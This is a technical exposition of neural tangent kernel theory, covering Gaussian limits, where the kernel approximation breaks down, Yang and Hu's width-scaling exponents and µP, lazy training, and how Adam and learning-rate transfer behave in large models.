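The output f_t(x) is a constant plus a weighted sum of initial outputs, which are jointly Gaussian in the infinite-width limit. Any such sum is Gaussian, so the trained outputs remain Gaussian over random initializations at every time t. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) gives explicit bounds for finite-width networks with one hidden layer on the distance between the trained network's output and its Gaussian limit at any positive training time.

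The network's random initial function still affects its trained outputs away from the training points. With one training point x and target 1, the final output at a test input x′ is

c + f₀(x′) − c f₀(x), where c = Θ(x′, x)/Θ(x, x).

At 60 degrees, c = 0.471. Training removes the initial error at x and carries the fraction c of this correction over to x′.

Gradient descent corrects the initial function using the tangent kernel, but the randomness in that function has covariance K₂, so the trained function is usually not a sample from a Bayesian posterior. Bayesian conditioning on the Gaussian process of initial functions would instead carry over the fraction K₂(x′, x)/K₂(x, x) of a correction at x to x′, which is 0.61 when the inputs are 60 degrees apart.

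Using Θ as the prior covariance does not solve the problem. Jacot and colleagues note that this prior gives the correct mean. At 60 degrees, however, its posterior has a standard deviation of 0.88, while the trained networks have one of 0.57. Multiplying Θ by a constant does not help either, because the constant would have to be 0.42 to match the variance at 60 degrees and 0.47 at 90 degrees. No single Gaussian process prior can therefore reproduce the trained distribution for every choice of training point in this example.

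According to Plenk and colleagues, earlier work found a similar ordering for the squared loss with added label noise. Ensembles of fully trained wide networks were more uncertain than Bayesian methods that treat only the last layer as random, but less uncertain than the posterior with Θ as its prior.

### More data and longer training

Both theorems hold for a fixed training set as the width grows. The constants in their bounds depend on the training set, so the theorems do not guarantee a constant kernel when the amount of data grows along with the width. More training points usually mean a longer initial error vector, and adding a point cannot raise the kernel matrix's smallest eigenvalue, λ_min. For two inputs 10 degrees apart, λ_min is 0.042, compared with 1 for a single input. The width requirement of Lee and colleagues contains the factor 1/λ_min⁴, which is about 300,000 times as large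 for the two inputs as for the single input.

Zhu calculated explicit widths for tanh networks with inputs of length 1 and a failure probability of at most 1 percent, using a numerical estimate of the smallest eigenvalue for each dataset.

| Training points | Input dimension | Width for the initial kernel to be close to its limit | Width for the kernel to stay close during training |
|---|---|---|---|
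| 16 | 8 | about 2 × 10⁸ | 2.5–5.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 32 | 16 | 4–9 × 10⁸ | 1.0–5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

These widths are sufficient but probably far from necessary, because each bound assumes the worst case and the overestimates multiply. In the smaller problem, a sharper estimate of the random fluctuations reduced the width needed for a fixed accuracy of the initial kernel by a factor of 36 to 53. But the width needed to guarantee that the kernel stays close during training is millions of times larger, so the theorem still does not cover practical widths.

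The error can converge even if the kernel changes considerably, as long as the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above some positive number. *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) uses this weaker condition on the finite network's own kernel to prove fast convergence within a local region. Such a result shows that training succeeds, but it does not give the closed-form curve, which requires a known and nearly constant kernel.

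If the error shrinks exponentially, the total training signal is finite, so the argument of Jacot and colleagues holds however long training lasts. If the error instead levels off above zero, the bound on the total signal grows in proportion to the training time. The exponent in Grönwall's inequality is this bound divided by √n, so the argument no longer shows that the kernel stays fixed once the training time reaches order √n. The kernel may still stay fixed, because a remaining error may produce no gradient.

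### When the kernel has a zero eigenvalue

If λ_min = 0, some pattern of errors has no effect on the outputs, so training with the limiting kernel never removes it. This happened with the six points spaced 60 degrees apart and their alternating targets. It also happens when a dataset contains the same input twice with different targets, which no function can fit.

In Zhu's example, the initial weights cause the failure. If all input weights and biases of a tanh network start at zero, every neuron starts where tanh has value 0 and slope 1. The kernel is then x·x′, as in a linear model, and it has a zero eigenvalue whenever there are more training points than input dimensions. Jacot and colleagues show that polynomial activation functions can have the same problem in networks with one hidden layer and certain input dimensions.

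The theorem of Lee and colleagues requires the kernel's eigenvalues to be positive, but the finite-time theorem of Jacot and colleagues does not. So even if an eigenvalue is zero, the kernel can stay constant on every finite time interval while part of the error remains.

For Gaussian weights without biases, λ_min is known to be positive for ReLU and tanh if no two training inputs lie on the same line through the origin. The six-point example violates this condition because it contains pairs of opposite inputs. *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (2026) studies the question for physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy differential equations as well as fit data. For linear equations, it proves that the limiting kernel exists and gives sufficient conditions for λ_min to be positive.

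### ReLU's kink

Neither theorem covers ReLU, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The Lipschitz bound on the derivatives fails in the running example. By the end of training at n = 10,000, about 16 neurons have switched off. The derivative of the output with respect to each of their input weights drops from aᵢ/√n to zero, even if the weight has barely moved. As a result, the vector of derivatives changes by about 0.06 instead of the 0.01 in the table, and the change shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/4).

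The kernel still converges because the neurons that switch off are a small fraction of the total. They lower the kernel by about 0.32/√n, or 0.003 at this width. This decrease is 16 times as large as the 0.0002 increase from the smooth changes, but it also vanishes as the network widens. Jacot and colleagues suspected that their smoothness conditions only simplified the proof.

ReLU has a kink at zero, so proofs for ReLU networks bound the number of neurons near the kink instead of relying on smoothness. In *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks*, El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues (2026) show that in networks with one hidden layer, with high probability, only a small fraction of the initial preactivations lie within a narrow margin of zero, whatever the input. Neurons outside the margin cannot switch on or off unless their weights move far. Together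 with bounds on the initial weights, the initial kernel and its smallest eigenvalue, this implies that the network stays close to kernel regression.

Their theorem also covers the error on new data. With early stopping and a width that grows polynomially with the number of training points, the average error falls at the best possible rate for the class of target functions, up to logarithmic factors. To bound the average, they replace the trained network with zero in the rare cases where the conditions fail.

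### Cross-entropy and outputs that grow without end

The argument fails at a different step for cross-entropy loss. For a two-class problem with a single output f, the loss on an example of the first class is ln(1 + e^(−f)), which keeps falling as f grows and never reaches a minimum. The parameters must therefore keep moving, and their distance from their starting point eventually exceeds any fixed bound.

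*The Asymptotic Spectrum of the Hessian of DNN Throughout Training* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2019) states that the kernel converges to its infinite-width limit on every finite time interval, for both cross-entropy and the squared loss. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) proves that, for fully connected and residual networks trained with cross-entropy, this convergence cannot be uniform over all training time. The results are compatible because a wide enough network's kernel stays nearly constant up to any fixed training time, but no finite width is enough for all times.

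In the running example, the failure can come very late if the network is wide. If no neuron switches off, the kernel is √(1 + 4f²/n) under any loss, so it has risen by 41 percent when f reaches √n/2. Under cross-entropy, f grows logarithmically with time. At η = 0.1, the 41 percent rise takes about a thousand steps at n = 100 but more than 10²² steps at n = 10,000. The 2025 paper concludes that the tangent kernel is a poor tool for studying classification. That conclusion seems too strong for very wide networks and ordinary training times, although harder datasets can require larger outputs much sooner.

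For networks with smooth activation functions trained by gradient flow, Plenk and colleagues prove that the network stays close to its linearization for all time in two cases. In the first case, the loss includes a penalty of (ρ/2)‖ω − ω(0)‖² for moving away from the initial parameters. Gradient flow never raises the total loss, so the penalty cannot exceed the initial loss L₀, and the parameters stay within a distance of √(2L₀/ρ) of their initial values. This bound does not require λ_min to be positive or the error to shrink. With L₀ = ln 2 and ρ = 0.01, the parameters move at most 12, whatever the width.

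In the second case, there is no penalty, but the targets assign a positive probability to every class. Label smoothing does this by replacing targets of 1 and 0 with less extreme values. If the target probability is 0.9 in a two-class problem, the output that minimizes the loss is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 instead of infinity. In both cases, the network differs from its linearization by order 1/√n, up to a power of log n.

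These results apply to the outputs before softmax, the function that turns them into probabilities. If softmax counts as part of the network, the tangent kernel changes during training even at infinite width, because the final layer is then nonlinear. Plenk and colleagues avoid this by treating softmax as part of the loss. The linearized network still predicts the probabilities, but its training equation generally has no closed-form solution, so it requires a numerical one.

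### Steps above the threshold

The condition η < 2/(λ_min + λ_max) is sufficient but not necessary for the linearized network to converge. Gradient descent multiplies each error pattern by 1 − ηλ at every step, so all patterns shrink if η is below 2/λ_max. For two training points 60 degrees apart, the theorem allows rates below 1, while the linearized network converges at any rate below 1.36. At η = 1.2, equal errors on the two points change sign and shrink by 23 percent at each step.

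At η = 1.5, equal errors grow by about 21 percent per step. The total distance the parameters move is then unbounded, and neither the first-exit argument nor its version for gradient descent applies. A finite network may still recover by moving to a region of lower curvature, but its kernel changes when it does. Theorems about gradient flow do not cover this failure.

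## Other ways to scale with width, and which of them learn features

The tangent kernel of an NTK network of large width n stays nearly constant during training because each hidden activation changes by only about 1/√n. This rate depends on how the factors in the network's formula and its learning rate scale with width, so other scalings can lead to other limits. Yang and Hu classified the possible limits for fully connected networks. In some of them, training still changes the hidden activations, so the network learns features even at infinite width.

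### Three exponents

Yang and Hu describe a scaling by how three quantities depend on the width n. In each layer, the effective weight is

W = n^(−a) ω, with ω initially drawn from N(0, n^(−2b)),

and gradient descent changes ω at the learning rate ηn^(−c). The exponent a sets the fixed multiplier, b sets the initial size of the trainable parameters, and c sets how the learning rate changes with width. The first layer, the hidden matrices and the output layer can each have their own a and b, but they share one c. The NTK parameterization has a = 0 in the first layer and a = ½ in all later ones, with b = 0 and c = 0 throughout. Constants such as σ_w and the input dimension d do not matter here, because they do not change with n.

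Different exponents can describe the same training. Suppose a rises by θ in every layer and b falls by θ. The effective weights start at the same size because a + b is unchanged. Their updates shrink by a factor of n^(2θ), because the multiplier enters once in the gradient and once in the conversion from ω back to W. Lowering c by 2θ cancels this factor. The exponents (a, b, c) and (a + θ, b − θ, c − 2θ) therefore give the same function at every training step.

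Training depends on the exponents only through a + b and 2a + c. An effective weight starts at size n^(−(a+b)), and gradient descent changes it as it would a standard weight with learning rate ηn^(−(2a+c)). For the hidden weights of an NTK network, the initial size is 1/√n and the learning rate is η/n. Setting θ = −½ changes the NTK exponents to a = 0, b = ½ and c = 1 for the hidden and output layers, which is the standard parameterization with a learning rate of η/n. The first layer gets a = −½ and b = ½, and the extra multiplier of √n preserves its higher effective learning rate.

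### Conditions for a usable limit

At the start of training, the preactivations must be of order 1. This requires a + b = 0 in the first layer, which adds up a fixed number of inputs, and a + b = ½ in the hidden matrices, which add up n random terms. The output layer needs only a + b ≥ ½, because the output can start at zero without causing problems.

During training, the important number is r, the exponent for which the last hidden layer's activations change by order n^(−r). It follows from counting factors of n in a single step. The step changes a hidden effective weight by n^(−(2a+c)) times the activation below it and the derivative of the output with respect to the preactivation above it. That derivative is about as large as an effective output weight, which has size n^(−s), where

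s = min(a_out + b_out, 2a_out + c).

The two terms in the minimum correspond to the initial output weights and to their updates, and the larger of the two sizes dominates. When the input passes through the layer again, n aligned terms add up and contribute a factor of n. The preactivations therefore change by order n^(−r), with

r = s + 2a + c − 1 for a hidden matrix, and r = s + 2a + c for the first layer.

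The first layer lacks the −1 because it has only d inputs. The layer with the smallest value determines r for the whole network.

Yang and Hu prove that a scaling is stable exactly when it meets the conditions at initialization and also satisfies

r ≥ 0, 2a_out + c ≥ 1 and a_out + b_out + r ≥ 1.

The condition r ≥ 0 keeps the hidden activations from growing with the width. The other two conditions apply the same reasoning to the output, which is also a sum of n aligned terms. One limits how much the output changes because of updates to the output weights, and the other limits how much it changes because the initial output weights act on changed activations. A stable scaling is nontrivial if at least one of these two conditions holds with equality. Otherwise, both effects vanish and the function never changes.

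For the NTK parameterization, s = min(½, 1) = ½. The first layer gives ½ + 0 and the hidden matrices give ½ + 1 − 1, so r = ½. Both output conditions hold with equality, since 2 · ½ + 0 = 1 and ½ + ½ = 1. The scaling is stable and nontrivial, and the activations change by order 1/√n, which matches the earlier count of individual updates.

Under these conditions, the standard parameterization also cannot learn features just by raising the learning rate. At a learning rate proportional to 1/√n, its hidden matrices reach r = 0, but 2a_out + c is only ½, so the output grows by a factor of √n. In general, the output can be stable at r = 0 only if a_out + b_out ≥ 1. The effective output weights then start at size 1/n or smaller, so the initial output, a random sum of n such terms, goes to zero as n grows. A network in this family therefore cannot learn features if it starts as a random function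 of order 1, as in Neal's Gaussian process limit.

### Mean-field scaling and the maximal update parameterization

Mean-field scaling is the older of the two best-known scalings with r = 0. In a network with one hidden layer, it divides the output sum by n instead of √n, so the output is an average over neurons, and it multiplies the learning rate by n. In the limit, the neurons form a continuous distribution of weights, and training moves this distribution.

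Extending this idea to deep networks is harder. According to Yang and Hu, some earlier proposals gave the hidden matrices effective weights of size 1/n, which left the function stuck at its initial value. Their own extension, the maximal update parameterization (µP), makes two changes to the standard parameterization. It divides the output by √n, which allows a learning rate that does not depend on n, and the hidden matrices then have r = 0. The first layer's preactivations would still change by only 1/n, so µP also multiplies that layer's effective learning rate by n.

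The table lists exponents for the first layer, the hidden matrices and the output layer, in that order. A dash means the network has only one hidden layer, so it has no hidden matrices.

| | Standard at rate η/n | NTK | Mean-field, one hidden layer | µP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (multiplier) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, ½, ½ | 0, –, 1 | −½, 0, ½ |
| b (initial size) | 0, ½, ½ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, –, 0 | ½, ½, ½ |
| c (learning rate) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
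| Initial effective output weight | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/n |
| Equivalent standard learning rates | η/n, η/n, η/n | η, η/n, η/n | ηn, –, η/n | ηn, η, η/n |
| r | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Limit | kernel | kernel | feature learning | feature learning |

The standard parameterization has r = ½ when the network has at least two hidden layers. With only one, r is 3/2, because the first layer trains even more slowly than the hidden matrices would.

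With one hidden layer, µP and mean-field scaling are equivalent because they have the same initial weights and effective learning rates. Compared with the NTK parameterization, µP divides the initial output weights by √n and multiplies the learning rate of every layer below the output by n. The smaller output weights reduce the gradients in those layers by a factor of √n, so their updates are √n times as large as in an NTK network, which raises the change in activations from order 1/√n to order 1.

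"Maximal" means that every layer's update changes the next preactivations or the output by order 1, the most that stability allows, and that changes in the features also change the output by order 1 through the initial output weights. Yang and Hu prove that µP is the only stable scaling with these properties, up to the symmetry. Other scalings with r = 0 leave some layers at their initial values in the limit.

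### The running example with moving features

Under mean-field scaling, the running example becomes f(x) = (1/n) Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢx), with a learning rate of 0.1n. The initial output has a typical size of 0.7/√n, so it goes to 0 as n grows and no longer has to be set to 0 for convenience.

In the first step, the derivative of the output with respect to aᵢ is ReLU(wᵢ)/n, and multiplying by the learning rate gives

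Δaᵢ = 0.1 ReLU(wᵢ), and Δwᵢ = 0.1aᵢ for neurons with wᵢ > 0.

The factors of n cancel, so each weight typically moves by 0.07 at any width, while in the NTK version it moves by 0.07/√n. The output still rises by about 0.1 because the larger movements pass through smaller output weights. After one step, the two versions therefore produce almost the same output, although their hidden layers have changed by very different amounts.

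The difference becomes large once gradient flow has fitted the target. The table compares the two versions at a width of 10,000, with the mean-field tangent kernel multiplied by n to account for the higher learning rate.

| Quantity at x = 1 | NTK | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| Typical initial output | 0.7 (taken as 0) | 0.007 |
| Typical change of a weight in the first step | 0.0007 | 0.07 |
| Output after the first step | 0.100 | 0.098 |
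| Feature kernel, before and after training | 0.5 and 0.5001 | 0.5 and 1.15 |
| Tangent kernel, before and after training | 1 and 0.997 | 1 and 2.16 |
| Neurons that switch off during training | 16 | about 900 |

The mean-field values in the last three rows depend only on proportions of neurons, so they are about the same at any large width. The tangent kernel more than doubles during training, and the network learns faster at the end than at the start, relative to its remaining error. ReLU's kink stops about 9 percent of all neurons from contributing even as the width grows, whereas in the NTK version that share shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

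### A kernel limit or feature learning, but not both

Yang and Hu call a limit "kernel" if every step changes the output at any input x by −ηK(x, xₜ) times the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at xₜ. Here xₜ is the training input used in that step, and K is a kernel that never changes. They define feature learning separately, as a change of order 1 in the typical activation of the last hidden layer.

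Their "dynamical dichotomy" theorem shows that every stable and nontrivial scaling in the family has either a limit with feature learning, if r = 0, or a kernel limit, if r > 0, but never both. The theorem excludes limits that the definitions alone would allow, such as one in which the features stay fixed but the output follows a rule that is quadratic in the error.

At r = ½, the preactivations move so little that every activation function is nearly linear over the range they cover, which produces kernel behavior. At r = 0, the activation function's curvature rules out a kernel limit. In a kernel limit, the change in output from one step is proportional to the learning-rate constant η. But the preactivations also move by an amount of order 1 that is proportional to η, and passing this movement through a bounded function such as tanh cannot give a change in output that keeps growing in proportion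 to η.

The proof assumes that the activation function is either tanh or a smooth, close approximation of ReLU. Yang and Hu expect the result to hold for typical nonlinear functions, but it fails for linear ones. Suppose the running example uses the identity instead of ReLU, with mean-field scaling, and only the input weights train. Each wᵢ, and therefore each activation, moves by order 1, so the network learns features. The output is also linear in the trained weights, and its kernel, (1/n) Σ aᵢ² xx′, never changes, so the network meets the definition of kernel behavior too. Training the output weights as well ends the kernel behavior, because the product of the two layers' changes no longer vanishes.

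The theorem also holds only if the number of training steps stays fixed as the width n grows. A finite NTK network trained with a learning rate above the linear limit can leave the kernel regime without contradicting the theorem, because the number of steps this takes grows with log n. The theorem doesn't classify particular finite networks, which can fall anywhere between the two types.

### What pretraining achieves in each limit

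Practitioners often train a network on one task with plentiful data and then reuse it for another. In the NTK limit, the earlier training doesn't help if a new output layer replaces the old one, because training leaves the feature kernel unchanged.

Yang and Hu prove that pretraining has no effect in any kernel limit, even if the whole network trains on the new task or a new deep network replaces the old output layer. With a new output layer, the network has the same tangent kernel as an untrained one. This result does not apply if the original output layer stays, because the learned function then carries over.

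Yang and Hu tested the consequences in 2020 on two tasks that depend on learned features. They used networks with one hidden layer and no activation function because the µP limit of a nonlinear network requires averages that quickly become intractable, whereas a kernel limit often has a closed formula. Even with a polynomial activation function, the degree of the polynomials to be averaged can double with every training step. The infinite-width limit of a linear µP network with one hidden layer, however, trains exactly like a small network. With the identity in place of ReLU, the mean-field version of the running example is equivalent to a network of two neurons, one starting with input weight 0 and output weight 1, and the other with input weight 1 and output weight 0.

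The first task was Word2Vec, an early method for learning a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word. The network receives the words surrounding a gap in a text and learns to identify the missing word. The hidden activations for a single word then serve as its embedding. Yang and Hu tested the embeddings with analogies. For example, the embedding of "man", minus that of "woman", plus that of "queen", should be closest to the embedding of "king". They trained on two Wikipedia datasets, text8 and the larger fil9, and measured the percentage of correct answers.

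| Text | µP, width 256 | µP, width 1,024 | µP, infinite width | NTK limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 | 41.58 | 42.56 | 43.31 | 0.0 |
| fil9 | 54.24 | 55.69 | 56.45 | 0.0 |

The theory predicts the zeros, however well the training is tuned. Each word has its own input weights, which start as independent random numbers. If training does not change them noticeably, the embeddings do not reflect meaning, and the answer is a random guess among the 71,288 remaining words of text8. Word2Vec is an extreme test because the inputs themselves contain no information about which words are related.

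The second task uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The network sees one example of each of five characters and has to classify new examples of them, so random guessing is right 20 percent of the time. Yang and Hu prepared the networks with MAML, a method that searches for initial weights from which a few gradient steps are enough to learn a new task. The network keeps its output layer, so the theorem about pretraining does not determine the result, and the kernel limits are less restricted than in the first task. The linear network's kernel limits reached 41.68 percent accuracy. A feature-learning network with eight hidden neurons reached 64.54 percent, and wider ones approached the µP limit's higher accuracy from below. The µP limit of the linear network also beat the kernel limits of ReLU networks, so on this task learning features improved accuracy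 more than a nonlinear activation function did.

In any scaling with r = 0, which feature learning requires, an infinitely wide network's outputs are the same for every random initialization at every step of training, whereas in the NTK limit they stay random. With r = 0, training several networks and comparing their predictions, a common way to estimate uncertainty, therefore doesn't work. In Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning*, a plain-language account of the work, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out this problem and calls for better ways to estimate uncertainty.

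### Width or scale as the cause of lazy training

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2019) traces linear behavior to a choice of scale that is often implicit, whereas Lee and colleagues' results present it as a property of wide networks. Chizat and colleagues call training "lazy" if a model stays close to its linearization until training stops, and they show that almost any differentiable model can behave this way, whatever its number of parameters.

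Their criterion compares two effects of one small gradient step. The step lowers the loss L by a fraction of about η‖∇L‖²/L. It also changes the model's derivatives by a fraction of at most η‖∇L‖ ‖D²f‖/‖Df‖, where Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Training is lazy if the loss can fall a long way before the derivatives change noticeably. For the squared loss, this is the case when

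κ = ‖f − y‖ ‖D²f‖/‖Df‖²

is much smaller than 1 at initialization. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Chizat and colleagues also prove that, after K steps of suitable size, the gap between the model and its linearization is at most about K²κ times the initial error.

The criterion separates the two versions of the running example. In the NTK version, the initial error is 1, ‖Df‖² is the tangent kernel, which is about 1, and ‖D²f‖ is 1/√n, so κ = 1/√n. In the mean-field version, ‖Df‖² and ‖D²f‖ are both 1/n, so κ = 1 at any width. For a general multiplier α(n) in front of the sum over neurons, Chizat and colleagues derive a bound on the average κ of order

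1/√n + 1/(nα(n)).

A wide network is therefore lazy under any multiplier α(n) for which nα(n) grows without bound as the width n increases. The NTK multiplier 1/√n meets this condition, since nα(n) = √n. The mean-field multiplier 1/n is the borderline case, since nα(n) = 1 at every width.

Multiplying a model's output by a large constant α has the same effect without any change in width. If the initial output is zero, the error stays the same, ‖D²f‖ grows by a factor of α and ‖Df‖² grows by α², so κ falls in proportion to 1/α. For example, the model f = α(ω₁ω₂ − ¼) has two parameters, which both start at 0.5, and a target of 1. At α = 1, the parameters must rise to about 1.12, and the tangent kernel becomes five times as large. At α = 100, they rise only to about 0.51, and the kernel grows by 4 percent. The learning rate has to fall by a factor of α² to keep the steps stable. Large initial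 weights have a similar effect. In the running example, doubling every initial weight changes laziness as much as multiplying the output by 4, provided the initial output stays small.

The two explanations are compatible. With independent random weights and the factor 1/√n in every layer, κ shrinks as the network widens, so width does make these networks lazy, because the factor 1/√n lets the scale of the model grow relative to each neuron's contribution. Chizat and colleagues accept that very wide networks with the usual initialization become lazy, but add that the networks that perform well are far from this limit. Width alone is not enough to make a network lazy, since a µP network can be infinitely wide and still learn features. Microsoft Research says the belief that width alone was enough was widespread at the time, because the NTK had dominated the theory of wide networks.

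In the comparison above, the mean-field features change by order 1 under gradient flow, whose steps are infinitely small. Small learning rates therefore don't explain the lack of feature learning in the NTK limit either, although people often give them as the reason.

The number of parameters affects what lazy training can achieve. Chizat and colleagues prove that a lazy model reaches zero training error if its initial derivatives let it change every training output independently, which requires at least as many parameters as outputs. With fewer parameters, it converges to a local minimum that may be far from the best one.

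They also compared the two multipliers by training a network on targets generated by a narrower one, which had three hidden neurons and 100-dimensional inputs. At large widths, the test error was high with the multiplier 1/√n but stayed close to zero with 1/n. The feature-learning network (1/n) could turn its neurons toward the three relevant directions, while the lazy one (1/√n) had to combine the random directions it started with. Chizat and colleagues also saw accuracy fall in image classifiers that they made lazy. Targets built from three neurons favor feature learning, so the size of the gap in the artificial task is weak evidence of how large it would be on other data.

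### Adam ignores the size of the gradient

All the exponents so far assume that each update is proportional to the gradient. In an NTK network, the derivative with respect to a hidden weight is of order 1/n, so these updates are small. Adam instead divides a running average of past gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, so the size of the gradient cancels. In the first step, each parameter moves by almost exactly η in the direction opposite to its gradient, however small the gradient is.

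The version of the running example with two hidden layers shows what follows. Its preactivations are hᵢ = (1/√n) Σ ωᵢⱼzⱼ, where the zⱼ are the first layer's activations. The gradient with respect to ωᵢⱼ has the sign of −aᵢ wherever zⱼ and hᵢ are positive, since the output is below the target. Adam therefore changes ωᵢⱼ by η times the sign of aᵢ, and the preactivation changes by

Δhᵢ = sign(aᵢ) · (η/√n) Σ zⱼ ≈ 0.4 η√n · sign(aᵢ),

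because the zⱼ average about 0.4. At η = 0.1, this is 0.4 at width 100 and 4 at width 10,000, compared with a typical initial preactivation of 0.7. The learning rate for hidden weights must fall at least as fast as 1/√n to keep the preactivations finite.

A learning rate of 0.1/√n changes each active neuron's preactivation by 0.04 at any width, which would count as feature learning. But these changes all have the same sign as the output weights that multiply them, so their effects on the output add up to about 0.016√n, or 0.16 at width 100 and 1.6 at width 10,000. To keep the output finite, the rate must be proportional to 1/n. At a rate of 0.1/n, each preactivation changes by 0.04/√n, and the change in the hidden matrix adds about 0.016 to the output at any width.

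Researchers disagree about this second requirement. Everett and colleagues distinguish between the alignment of weight updates with the activations they multiply and the alignment of feature changes with the initial output weights. Yang and Hu assume that both kinds occur in full at the output layer, and in their theory the second kind prevents standard and NTK networks from learning features at any learning rate. Everett and colleagues instead assume that the second kind stays small, and they calculate the largest stable learning rate for each layer with either full alignment between updates and activations or none.

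Yang and Littwin (2023), in *Tensor Programs IVb*, keep the stricter assumption and choose learning rates that lead to a kernel limit. The table shows how an NTK network's learning rates depend on n under each set of assumptions.

| Layer | Gradient descent, full alignment (Everett) | Adam, full alignment (Everett) | Adam, no alignment (Everett) | Adam, kernel limit (Yang and Littwin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
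| Input | √n | 1 | 1 | 1/√n |
| Hidden | √n | 1/√n | 1 | 1/n |
| Output | 1 | 1/√n | 1 | 1/√n |

In the example, the alignment with the output weights is complete in the first step, since Δhᵢ has the same sign as aᵢ for every active neuron, but it may not stay complete in long training runs. Everett and colleagues measured the overall alignment between weights and activations in language models, on a scale where 0.5 means none and 1 means full. It began at 0.5. In the output layer, it peaked between 0.7 and 0.8 for standard and NTK networks and rose above 0.9 for µP and mean-field networks. These measurements combine all sources of alignment, so they do not isolate the one in dispute, but they suggest that the strict theory is too conservative at practical widths. Even with full alignment, an output that grows as 0.016√n would not become a serious problem until the network is thousands of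 neurons wide.

Yang and Littwin prove that, with the rates in the last column, an NTK network trained with Adam has an infinite-width limit whose features do not change. The change in the function at each step again depends only on past and present errors. But this dependence is no longer linear, so a nonlinear "neural tangent operator" replaces the tangent kernel. The same dichotomy holds, with this operator in place of the kernel.

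A simplified Adam without memory moves every parameter according to the sign of its gradient, and this nonlinearity changes the shape of the training curve. In the running example, with one training point and learning rates of 0.1/√n, each step moves the output by about 0.08 toward the target, whatever the size of the error. The output climbs in a straight line, reaches 0.96 after 12 steps and 1.04 after 13, and then alternates between these values. Gradient descent instead removes a tenth of the remaining error per step. With several training points in a batch, the sign of a sum of gradients has no simple relation to the individual errors, and no fixed kernel describes the update.

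Adam has another constant that depends on width, the small number ε that it adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Adam no longer cancels the size of gradients that are much smaller than ε. This can happen in wide networks, because the hidden gradients shrink as 1/n in an NTK network and as n^(−3/2) in a deep mean-field network. Yang and Littwin multiply the gradients by a power of n before Adam processes them. Everett and colleagues propose Adam-atan2, a variant without ε. Once they had removed the problem, parameterizations that are equivalent in theory also performed very similarly in practice.

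### µP in the training of large models

Large language models are trained with Adam or close relatives of it, and µP has become a tool for choosing their learning rates. If a network's features and outputs change by the same amounts at every width, the best learning rate should stay about the same. Engineers can then search for it on a small model and reuse it on a large one, which avoids many expensive training runs. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Hayou (2026) with the first formal proof that learning rates transfer across widths. The proof covers linear networks, so the evidence for the nonlinear models used in practice is still mostly experimental.

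Each new architecture needs its own derivation of the scaling. The same paper studies transfer in models that combine attention with state-space layers, which carry a running summary through a sequence. *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the scaling for grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share part of their computation. The shared weights make the matrices rank-deficient, so the usual argument about their size has to change.

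Transfer also has limits. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which transfer worked mainly early in training and needed adjustments to weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, to last longer. Scalings other than µP also allow transfer. Everett and colleagues trained transformers of 14 widths, with up to 26.8 billion parameters, and achieved transfer with all four parameterizations once each layer had a suitable learning rate. Their best results came from the standard parameterization, with a constant rate across widths for the embedding layer, which converts words into activations, and rates proportional to 1/n for all other layers.

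This agrees with *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026), which found that most of µP's advantage under AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, comes from the embedding layer. With one global learning rate, that layer learns too slowly, and training becomes unstable. Raising its rate by a factor of n made training much smoother and improved hyperparameter transfer.

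This result is less surprising given how the learning rates scale with the width n. Under Adam, µP's effective learning rate is independent of n in the first layer and proportional to 1/n in every other layer. The standard parameterization has the same rates once its embedding layer gets the extra factor of n, and so does an NTK network at the full-alignment rates of Everett and colleagues. The only remaining difference is that µP's initial output weights are smaller by a factor of √n.

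## How closely finite networks follow the limit

The theorems about the NTK limit give little practical guidance on how wide a finite network must be to follow it. Zhu calculated widths of more than 10¹⁵ neurons for a problem with 16 training points. In experiments, however, much narrower networks, with a few thousand neurons per layer, can follow the limit closely if they train at low learning rates, but the settings that give the best accuracy often take networks far from it.

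### Early tests of the kernel and the training path

In 2018, Jacot and colleagues compared ReLU networks of different widths with the predictions of their theory. They first plotted the tangent kernel between one fixed point on the unit circle and all other points on it. The networks had three hidden layers of width 500 or 10,000, with ten random initializations for each width. The average kernel was nearly the same at both widths, but individual kernels varied less in the wider networks. After 200 training steps, the kernel had clearly "inflated" at width 500 but hardly at all at width 10,000. In the running example, the kernel also grows, by about 2/n, if no neuron switches off.

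Another experiment tested the predicted distribution of trained outputs. Ten networks of width 50 and ten of width 1,000 were trained on four points on a circle for 1,000 steps. At both widths, the mean and spread of the outputs were close to those of the limiting Gaussian, although ten networks per width are too few to reveal small differences.

Jacot and colleagues used 512 MNIST digits to test how closely finite networks follow the predicted path of training. They set the targets to the initial outputs plus half of the kernel eigenvector with the second-largest eigenvalue (0.00108). The outputs of an infinitely wide network would move in a straight line to these targets, with about a third of the error remaining at t = 1,000. Among networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the wider ones stayed closer to the straight line and to the predicted speed.

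The narrower networks converged faster, which surprised Jacot and colleagues. They suggest that the kernel's inflation caused this, since a larger kernel has the same effect as a higher learning rate. They add that this isn't necessarily an advantage for narrow networks, because a wide network's more stable kernel may allow a higher learning rate.

In 2019, Lee and colleagues measured how the changes shrink as width increases. They trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 2¹⁷ (about 131,000) steps at a learning rate of 1.0.

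| Quantity | Relative change during training |
|---|---|
| Input and output weights | of order 1/√n |
| Hidden weights | of order 1/n |
| Tangent kernel | close to 1/n |
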